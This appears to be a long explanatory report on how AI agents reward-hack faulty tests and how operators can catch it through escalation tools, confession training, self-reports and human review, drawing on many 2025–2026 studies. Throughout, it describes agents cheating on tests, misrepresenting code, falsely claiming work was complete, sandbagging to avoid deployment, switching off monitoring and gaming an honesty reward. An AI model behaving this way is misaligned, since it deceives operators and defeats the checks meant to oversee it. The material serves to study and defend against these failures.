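| Grok 4.5 | 37.8% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |

Four models stopped cheating with the policy alone. GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok 4.5 needed the tool as well, and the two Gemini models never stopped. Zero cases of cheating in 45 runs is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model that cheats 6% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of completing 45 runs without cheating.

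Gomez screened 14 models and kept those that cheated in at least 8% of runs with no safeguard in place. A single run made the difference for one model, which was excluded with three cheating runs while another was included with four out of 45. Because the screening runs also appear to serve as the baseline, chance may have slightly inflated the baseline cheating rate. A bigger limitation is that all nine problems come from one benchmark and contain only a few types of defect. Gomez calls the evidence for other problems suggestive rather than definitive.

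### The tool or the words around it

The two-by-two design does not fully separate the effects of the tool and the policy. The tool's description included the statement that a report is "always preferable to a shortcut or manipulated solution", so agents with only the tool also got some advice against cheating. The wording also changed in the combined condition, where agents were told that they had to escalate any conflict with the policy and that escalating would not count as failing. Some of the improvement may come from that wording.

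Gomez also tried a brief instruction not to reward hack, with no tool and no policy document. Cheating fell only to 16.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated twice as often as before. The instruction told agents not to complete the task if they met a conflict, but not what to do instead. A run with this instruction cost about 17% more than a run with the tool and the policy, possibly because some agents deliberated longer. Adding the tool and the policy did not detectably raise the cost over the baseline.

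An earlier experiment gives better evidence that agents need a working way to stop, as well as an instruction to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents software tasks with tests that contradicted the specification. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the software kept returning the failed tests and asking for another attempt. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in the version where tests also contradicted each other. The researchers then gave agents a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

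Agents do not need a special tool to report a broken test. Ozer and Nti's agents could explain the problem in their ordinary report. But agents rarely do this unprompted. Across all of Gomez's runs, including those with the brief instruction, a monitor found agents expressing concern about the tests in 44%, but only 12% of submitted answers mentioned such a concern.

### Preventing and surfacing with one report

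Of the 154 reports that agents filed, 152 (98.7%) came from runs without reward hacking. Most runs had no reward hacking anyway, so about 140 of the reports would have come from such runs even if reporting and reward hacking were unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides stronger evidence of a link. With the tool and the policy, it reported in 24 of its 45 runs and reward hacked in 11. If the two were unrelated, about six runs would have had both, but none did.

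Gomez concludes that the channel redirects agents from cheating to reporting. That seems right for some runs, but many reports did not replace any cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in six runs without safeguards but filed 21 reports when it had the tool and the policy, so most of those reports probably came from runs in which it would otherwise have failed honestly. Those reports prevented no cheating at the time, but the operator learned from them about a defect that might lead another agent to cheat.

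The reports also revealed defects that monitoring missed. In the 720 runs with the tool, a monitor that read agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the actual defect in 275 runs (38.2%). Adding the reports raised the total to 348 (48.3%), though the 73 additional runs came from a set of only nine faulty problems. The reports may help most with models whose visible reasoning reveals little. The monitor identified the defect in 176 of Claude Fable 5's 225 runs but in only 23 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Sol filed 28 accurate reports in the 90 runs where it had the tool.

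One accurate report can prevent a lot of later cheating if somebody acts on it. In the baseline, 31 of the 85 cheating runs were on the problem about pairs of numbers. In its report on that problem, Claude Fable 5 recommended a checker that tests whether a pair is valid instead of comparing it with a stored answer. That fix would remove the motive for more than a third of the baseline cheating, even among agents that never file reports. Agents hardly cheated on nine other problems that had sound tests.

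A report can also reveal that an agent has misunderstood its task. Gomez points out that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in kept going for days after they had the correct answer to their test, because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. A person who read this in a report could have corrected them. But agents can only report problems they can see, and they almost never identified the one defect, out of nine, that existed only in hidden test data.

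### When the agent has to report itself

When an agent reports a broken test, it blames the test and gets out of an impossible task. Reporting its own misbehaviour is harder, because the agent has to recognise that it did something wrong and may have to give up a good result. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) studied whether models report themselves voluntarily. They gave four models maths and science questions with a misleading hint or a supposedly leaked answer, and requests for advice that included personal facts, such as the user's age. The models could call a tool to report their own sycophancy, reward hacking or bias to an AI or human monitor. GPT-5 judged which cases deserved a report.

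When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it. The rate rose to 87% when the instructions required them to use at least one of the monitoring tools, some of which switched monitoring off. When their evaluation depended on using one of these tools, the rate reached 147% because they filed more reports than there were cases to report.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never report high-severity misbehaviour and hardly ever report medium-severity cases, but that conclusion appears to rest on the models' own severity ratings. The models left many cases unreported, but they did report 478 that the judge rated medium or high, and they labelled 474 of those as low. An operator who sorts reports by the agent's own rating would therefore leave nearly all the serious ones until last.

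Some of this may be honest disagreement. The models played down bias more than anything else, and the judge counted advice as seriously biased if the user's age substantially changed it, though a financial adviser would normally give a 68-year-old different advice from a 30-year-old. Golchin and Wetter treat low reporting as unwillingness, since the models were able to use the tool, but a model may also fail to report a problem because it doesn't classify it as one.

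The tool's design probably matters too. Its description said that a report would not stop the task, unblock the model's work or give it new information, whereas Gomez's receipt said that agents could stop trying. Nobody has tested both kinds of report with the same models and tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the subject of the report and how much from what the agent gets in return. Developers can train models to report themselves, but an operator usually has to rely on what the model volunteers.

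When the models could choose among an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they mostly chose the AI monitor or the junior. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for lenient oversight. It could also be a sensible way to save senior staff's time, at least for minor cases. But since the models called almost everything minor, an operator should decide where a report goes rather than the agent.

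### Reports about other agents, and to outsiders

An agent can report another agent's cheating without confessing to anything, but if it has broken the same rule, the report may draw attention to its own conduct. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three agents in a team with a scripted fourth that announced in the team chat that it had cheated on a faulty test. Two Claude models, which never cheated, mentioned this in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, so its failure to mention the cheating is not evidence that it was unwilling to report it. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made no reliable difference.

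The scripted teammate had more influence when it set a good example. When it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, the share of agents that cheated fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Among DeepSeek agents, the share fell from 78% to 45%. An operator could perhaps use this by showing agents an example of a report that a person accepted. However, the honest message did not reduce cheating in teams that mixed models from different companies.

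An agent may also refuse to join in something harmful and still tell nobody. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained one model to run teams of up to nine agents that shared a reward. In tests at several stages of training, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, but in both scenarios the agents reported the problem to humans less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded outside reports, although they have not isolated the cause. A refusal keeps one agent out of the attack, but the operator may learn nothing about the others. Operators should therefore retest the reporting channel whenever they change models.

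Some agents take their concerns to people outside the organisation. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance and targeting. The model sometimes refused and sometimes only improved the email, but sometimes it added its concerns to the text, which would have sent them to the investors. In a test by Zarov and colleagues, some agents reported a falsified safety document to a regulator. Such a disclosure may be justified, but the invented tip to the Philadelphia police shows that an agent can also send outsiders something false. Operators need to decide in advance who should receive which kind of report and whether the agent may contact outsiders itself, because an agent with unrestricted email access can otherwise make that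 decision for them.

### Too many reports, or no answer

In Gomez's experiment, 153 of the agents' 154 reports named the real defect. But agents had the tool only on problems that contained a defect, so the experiment could not measure how often they would report a sound test. That rate matters because most tests in ordinary work are presumably sound. Suppose 20 of an operator's 1,000 tasks have a broken test. If agents report 26% of the broken tests and wrongly report 1% of the others, the operator gets about five real reports and ten false ones.

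*AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a way to measure both errors, using pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask in the other. An agent that always asks would do well on half of the tasks and badly on the rest. An operator could build a small set of such pairs from its own work. For example, the retailer could pair a true duplicate with a father and son who share a name.

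To decide when an agent should ask a person, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the harm from a wrong decision against the person's time, much as an operator would when choosing a monitor's threshold. This requires a good estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, but the study found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it. Instructions that produce a sensible number of reports from one model may therefore produce far too many or too few from another.

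Unanswered reports are a separate problem. Gomez's runs lasted at most 20 minutes and agents got only the automatic receipt, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent waits a day for a reply or learns from its notes that nobody dealt with its last five reports. In Anthropic's January incident, nobody responded to the repeated attempts to quit either.

Golchin and Wetter tested a milder failure. They rewarded models for using the monitoring tools, but blocked the first two calls to whichever tool a model chose and told it to try again. In most runs, the model switched to a different monitor after one blocked call. Kimi K2.6 gave up after one blocked request for monitoring in about a third of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of its runs when it had one AI and one human monitor. If a reporting channel is often out of order, an agent may therefore fail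 to make reports it was willing to make.

### Models that hide their aims

All this evidence concerns agents that met an obstacle or gave in to a temptation. A model with hidden aims might cheat even when nothing blocks its task, and a way to report a broken test would not address its reason for cheating. It could also report trivial faults to seem cooperative. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, so acting on an agent's accusation without checking it is risky.

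Some evidence suggests that models with strong objections may bypass a reporting channel. In a study of AI research work, Anthropic found that some models that objected to an experiment secretly changed it instead of refusing or escalating. *Making deals with AIs* explores a more ambitious approach, rewarding a misaligned model for revealing itself. An early model with little chance of escaping might prefer a modest reward to a gamble, but only if it believes that people will keep their side of the deal.

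We can't yet safely assume that Gomez's 78% reduction applies to such a model. The channel is still worth having, because many agents that cheat on a broken test probably have no deeper plan. But the operator also needs access limits and a monitor that don't rely on the agent's cooperation.

### What the operator has to do with a report

The operator should first name a recipient who can change whatever the report is about. For a coding agent, that means someone who is allowed to edit the tests. At the retailer, it means someone who can change the Friday target or the merge rules. A shared inbox is a poor substitute if everyone assumes somebody else is reading it. The recipient should also judge how serious the report is without relying on the agent's rating.

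The operator should then promise a response time that staff can keep, and decide what happens if they miss it. A reply by ten the next morning is enough for most office work, as long as the agent does not treat silence as permission.

The disputed part of the task should stay paused until the reply comes. The software has to enforce the pause, since an agent with a deadline may otherwise go back to the shortcut. The agent can still work on the rest of the task. The retailer's agent, for example, could set aside the 140 doubtful entries and keep merging clear duplicates, as long as it cannot merge the doubtful ones.

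Finally, somebody has to fix the defect and rerun the work it affected. If the retailer's agent reports different people who share a name, the manager has to lower the target or write a rule for such cases, or the agent will face the same conflict the following Friday. It also helps to plant a few tasks with known faults and count how many the agent reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports in its 45 runs with the tool and the policy, although every problem contained a defect. An operator who saw only the empty inbox might have concluded that the tests were fine. The retailer could check its own agent by planting a father and son with the same name among its records.

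## Training models to admit what they did wrong

An escalation tool helps only if the model uses it, and most models rarely report their own misbehaviour unprompted. Developers can try to train them to do so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt, in which a model answers a request and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Because the confession comes after the answer, it can't prevent a violation, but it can reveal one that the answer conceals.

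### A second answer with its own reward

After the model answers, whoever runs it sends a message asking for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything that was ambiguous or needed a judgement call. In training, another AI model grades this account for honesty alone. The grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

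In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, which makes the letter look correct to a careless grader. In its confession, it marked the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, about a quarter of the training rewarded only the confession, and the rest rewarded only the task. Because the grader doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model broke a rule, developers could add confessions to all their training tasks, so the model would not learn to be candid only in obvious honesty tests.

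### Why a separate reward should help

Suppose a developer is training an agent like the furniture retailer's. The agent merges doubtful records to reach its target, and the grader gives it 1 point. The agent then has to write a report.

With a single reward, the grader reads the report and takes the point back if the agent admits the bad merges. It also detects 30% of false denials and takes the point back for those. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the first point whatever it writes, and a second judge gives another point if it accepts the report as honest. This judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 70% of false denials.

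| Report after cheating | Single reward, on average | Separate reward for the answer | Separate reward for the report, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Admits it | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

The single reward trains the agent to deny what it did wrong, but it learns to admit it when the answer and the report are rewarded separately. The agent then gets the same point for its answer whether it admits or denies, and only the reward for its report differs. This works as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

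The confession judge can therefore be quite inaccurate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession would earn more than a false one if the judge could verify true admissions more than half the time. Verifying them is usually easy, since the model can show how it cheated.

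OpenAI tested the idea on the word-count task with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge with bracketed numbers, so the judge became less accurate about the answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet the model became more honest in them and eventually admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for the theory, but the task favours it, because even a weak judge can check a sentence's length once the model admits it is wrong.

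The method fails when the judge is more likely to accept a false denial than a true admission. Suppose the agent has tampered with a complicated measurement. If the judge detects the tampering only 2% of the time, it accepts 98% of denials. If it also misunderstands and rejects 10% of true admissions, training favours denial. An agent might also admit a few small faults and leave out the serious one that the judge would never find. Both problems probably get worse as models become better at predicting what a judge will miss.

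Separate rewards also remove only the motive for hiding misbehaviour that comes from training. A deployed model that wanted to avoid being replaced, for example, would still have a reason to hide what it had done.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested the trained model on unfamiliar tasks designed to make it hallucinate, break instructions, hack or scheme (secretly pursue other aims). On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all runs. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves, so a model that broke instructions in only 4% of runs would score slightly better even if it never confessed.

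The share of violations left unadmitted is much higher, at about 26%. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3%. The model confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 sets of tests.

Models can also confess to things they did not do. OpenAI charts these false confessions but gives no overall rate in its announcement, and describes errors in confessions as typically benign. An operator would need the rate because false confessions, like false reports of broken tests, can outnumber true ones. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in one of every 200 runs, confesses to 74% of these violations and falsely confesses in 2% of the other runs. In 10,000 runs, the operator would get 37 true confessions and 199 false ones.

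Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, it usually gave an accurate account even before this training. When it had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure.

Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In this test, the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform on purpose. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it wanted to stay below the threshold. That admission may be enough for an operator who only needs to correct the answers, but a developer who wants to know whether the model acts to protect its own deployment also needs the explanation.

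Confessions were still a research tool when OpenAI announced them, and Particle News reported that ChatGPT did not use them. It is unclear whether any product has used them since. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment in all external use that involves tools. It also reports that Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that a monitor is less able to tell what the model is doing. Confessions might partly make up for this, since they still worked in OpenAI's experiments when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

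### Mistakes the model does not notice

OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This eases the worry that models deliberately conceal mistakes, but it means confessions will miss many ordinary errors. If the retailer's agent thinks a father and son are the same customer, it will honestly report that it merged only duplicates.

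Agents are more likely to report a problem when something draws their attention to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value that looked plausible.

A confession also follows a fixed format, so the model may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reasoning might reveal such a problem. In their first comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged confessions, because some tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, and following a hint is not necessarily a violation.

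### Violations the model knows about

In ordinary reports, agents also leave out things they know. Ozer and Nti examined 467 runs in which agents cheated on a test that contradicted its specification. In their reasoning, the agents recognised the contradiction in 97% of these runs, but they clearly explained it to the user in only 30%. In 22%, they misrepresented the code as following the specification. Kimi K3 disclosed at least part of what it had done in all 83 of its cheating runs, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash misrepresented its code in 64 of 120.

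*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, found a similar pattern. Agents that had cheated mentioned the conflict between the tests and the instructions in about 51% of their reports, compared with 83% for agents that had not. Reports are therefore less complete in the runs where the operator most needs them.

Simply asking a model about its work after a task ends can do a lot to bring cheating to light. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) studied 55 runs in which Claude models had cheated by writing a special case into their code to satisfy a faulty test. In the 52 runs by Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the models never mentioned the special case while they worked. After each task, Ghosh asked the agent what it had changed, why, and what else the user should know, and all 55 reports named the special case.

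The models had mostly written no visible text before the question, so they were not necessarily concealing the cheat by not mentioning it. Ghosh had not trained them to confess. An operator may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of a confession by asking for one, at least when the agent has just written the cheat into its own code.

Asking models to report what they had done worked much less well in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it hadn't.

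The contrast may come from what the researchers asked and when. Ghosh asked a separate question after the work was finished, while Smyth and colleagues' agents described their coverage in the review itself. Recalling one special case is also easier than keeping track of many files. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates do not apply to every review.

Agents that falsely claimed their review was complete missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone had to finish it.

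Training a model to be honest in one situation may not be enough. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. More encouragingly, *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that agents trained to flag their own misbehaviour also did so in situations the training had not covered.

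### Gaming a reward for honesty

A model can learn to satisfy an honesty judge without becoming more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that this had happened in February, while it was training Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks before continuing.

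If a judge penalises every undisclosed fault but not unnecessary warnings, the model's safest strategy is to warn about everything. When a report lists 20 possible faults and only one is real, the judge may count it as complete, but the operator has to check all 20.

OpenAI's method partly protects against this, because the judge also grades whether the model is right about each instruction, so a false admission should lower the reward. The list of uncertainties looks more vulnerable, since the judge rewards the model for covering them all. In the word-count experiment, the model remained accurate about answers that did follow the instructions. But a word count leaves little room for vague caveats, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on a long business report.

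Honesty training could also affect the model's ordinary work, because OpenAI trains the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training only an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its task, so training it cannot change how the main model behaves. The developer still needs a reliable way to judge the reports.

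### Comparing the report with the record

Whether a false report is a mistake or a lie, the operator needs other evidence to find out what happened. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents continuously on isolated virtual machines and gave them email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and a command line. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents or tried to break them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. These false reports included claims that confidential information had been deleted when it was still accessible.

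The study shows that this happens but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and their setup did not follow the agent software's security recommendations. The Replit agent made the opposite mistake when it said that a recoverable database could not be recovered.

The final state of a system does not always show what an agent did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file could run in place of the software an agent meant to use. Agents mentioned the problem in thirteen reports, but in three of these they denied that the planted code had run. Independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file that the code left behind, so an inspector who looked only at the final folder could have reached the wrong conclusion.

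The log therefore has to record each change as it happens, and the agent must not be able to edit the log. Ghosh kept a signed log of every tool call outside the agent's sandbox. In a scripted demonstration, one edit to a transcript on the agent's machine hid two actions from a simple checker, but the signed log still contained both. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 pilot runs, so the signed log is a precaution against possible tampering.

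A log can also miss what a report reveals. Fixed rules applied to Ghosh's records caught only 27 of the 55 cheating runs, because some special cases looked like ordinary code. An AI judge that read only the agents' final reports caught all 55. In an earlier pilot with a small model, nine runs looked like false claims of success from the record alone, but the agent had reported changing the faulty test in all nine. Ghosh recommends giving the record to a judge as evidence rather than replacing the judge with it.

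An AI judge may be too suspicious, though. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave three models a verified record and tested whether they could tell honest reporters from lying ones. Qwen 72B identified every liar but, in the simplest case, cleared only 62% of honest reporters. A person should therefore check the evidence before accepting such a judge's accusation that an agent lied.

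### Using self-reports in practice

Operators should ask for the self-report after the agent has submitted its work and can no longer change it. It is best to use a separate message with specific questions about which instructions the agent broke, what it left undone and what it changed outside the task. The software should store the reply where the agent can't edit it. The retailer could ask how many records the agent merged and which merges were doubtful. Any operator can do this, although a model without confession training may give less candid answers.

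Somebody then has to compare a sample of reports with system records. An employee can use the retailer's database log to count how many records the agent merged, then look at a few pairs to see whether they belonged to the same person. The sample should include reports in which the agent admits nothing, since nobody would otherwise examine them. If an employee checks 30 randomly chosen reports and finds no false ones, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 10%. It takes about 300 checks with no false reports to bring that limit down to 1%. A small retailer will not manage this every week, so it could also check every report on work that is hard to reverse.

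The operator should also avoid penalising honesty. Suppose the developer in the earlier example started deducting half a point whenever an agent admitted cheating. An admission would then earn 0.45 on average and a denial 0.70, so training would teach the agent to deny cheating. Any deduction above 0.25 would have the same effect. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour selects for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones.

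Most operators don't train models, but they can create a similar pressure to hide faults when they choose one. If the retailer compares two agents by how many faults they admit, it may pick the one that hides more. It should instead count the faults it finds in the records and treat a concealed fault as worse than an admitted one. A manager who keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until its reports look clean creates the same problem. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the graders used in training may already make this mistake by rating an honest account of partial work below a false claim that the work is finished.

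The operator can still act on what an agent admits. The retailer has to separate the wrongly merged accounts, and it may need to restrict the agent's access. An agent that keeps no memory between runs cannot learn from these responses to hide its mistakes, unless the developer later trains it on records of them or the agent can read notes about what happened after earlier confessions.

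## What supervising agents asked of a biology laboratory

An employee who compares an agent's report with the log has to recognise bad work that looks good. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes what this required in a computational biology laboratory. A team of biologists and computer scientists there was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do ordinary laboratory work by methods scientists would accept.

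The team wrote small, repeatable tasks, such as computing a statistic or drawing a plot, and ran different agents on them under fixed conditions. Nobody watched the agents continuously, but the researchers examined the outputs and logs afterwards. Passi and Singh took notes at meetings with the researchers in late 2025. Because the incidents come from tests, they show how a fault can escape notice but not how often agents commit such faults in research that people rely on.

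### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed first, then averages those figures across the group.

The agent took one fly with a lot of tracking data and used its speeds for the whole group instead of each fly's own. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

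In an invented example, three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, so their average speed is 10. An agent that uses only the middle fly also gets 10, but with either of the others it would get 4 or 16, which is far too low or far too high. An agent that uses one fly also cannot tell how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before claiming that flies in general respond to light.

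The team discovered the shortcut only when reviewing the agent's steps. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Someone who could read the code but did not know why the laboratory averages each fly separately might have accepted the shortcut.

### A shift of one frame

Another task was to label each moment of a leg's movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. The agent had to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise and treat speeds below a cutoff as stance. It also had to leave out periods when the fly was grooming or standing still. Those periods were listed in a separate file, which had to match the speeds frame by frame.

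Ryo warned of an easy mistake at this point. Python and MATLAB are both programming languages common in laboratories, but Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible. If a step takes 15 frames, ten in stance and five in swing, the shift mislabels one frame at each of the two changes between stance and swing, or about 13% of the data.

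Ryo's quick check was to plot the tips of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check cannot reveal the one-frame shift, because shifted lines still alternate. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how flies walk and how two programming languages index data.

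### How much to tell the agent

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

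An operator who only wants the work done need not worry about giving the agent the solution, but somebody has to think of it first. To tell an agent to average each fly separately, a scientist must foresee that the agent might not do so. The furniture retailer had the same problem with customers who share a name.

### Why a pause button is not enough

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight of an agent has four conditions. Knowledge means understanding what it can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its results. Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools or ruling out a method. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, correct or reverse its work.

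Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh find that companies building agents tend to concentrate on it, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done. A pause button would not have helped with the fly task, because the run looked successful throughout. At the retailer, a manager watching the agent on Thursday evening would have seen the number of duplicates fall towards the target, which looks like progress. If the agent merged a pair every two seconds, it would finish all 140 in under five minutes.

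People can supervise an agent before, during or after a run. Auditing afterwards caught the single fly, but it can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces, producing a raw log of 7,230 words.

Monitoring during the run leaves less time to understand a fault, so Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that bear directly on the method, such as Ryo's plot of the legs, instead of a scrolling list of everything the agent does. However, this team reviewed runs afterwards, so the fieldwork offers little direct evidence about live monitoring.

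Steering takes place before the run. It includes fixed limits, such as which folders the agent may open and how much computing time it may use, and guidance, such as revising its plan or breaking up a large task.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

One laboratory is limited evidence for general claims, and this one was unusual because its staff were experts whose job was to find faults, so an ordinary office might do worse. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of supervision on 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program passed the compulsory checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

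They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| What happened when people missed the defect | Cases |
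|---|---|
| They ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| They tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only the last four cases were failures to intervene successfully. In the other 39, people didn't know there was anything to fix, though most had looked. This is good support for Passi and Singh's view that knowledge and observation matter more than another button.

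Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These rates will not carry over to other work, because the researchers had planted the defects, and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Interviews suggest that professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their supervising in advance, by setting limits and planning with the agent, and aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and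 colleagues' experiment. Samir Passi worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the experiment itself.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. The participants generally completed the simple tasks, but many misunderstood what the agents could do, and the agents sent more messages than they could comfortably follow.

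Human supervision is nevertheless the norm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs give people less to review, but an agent can substitute one fly for a group in a single step.

### When the agent is usually right

Passi and Singh also claim that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, although they have to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this applies to AI agents too, but describes the evidence as still emerging.

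Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of it within a single session. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

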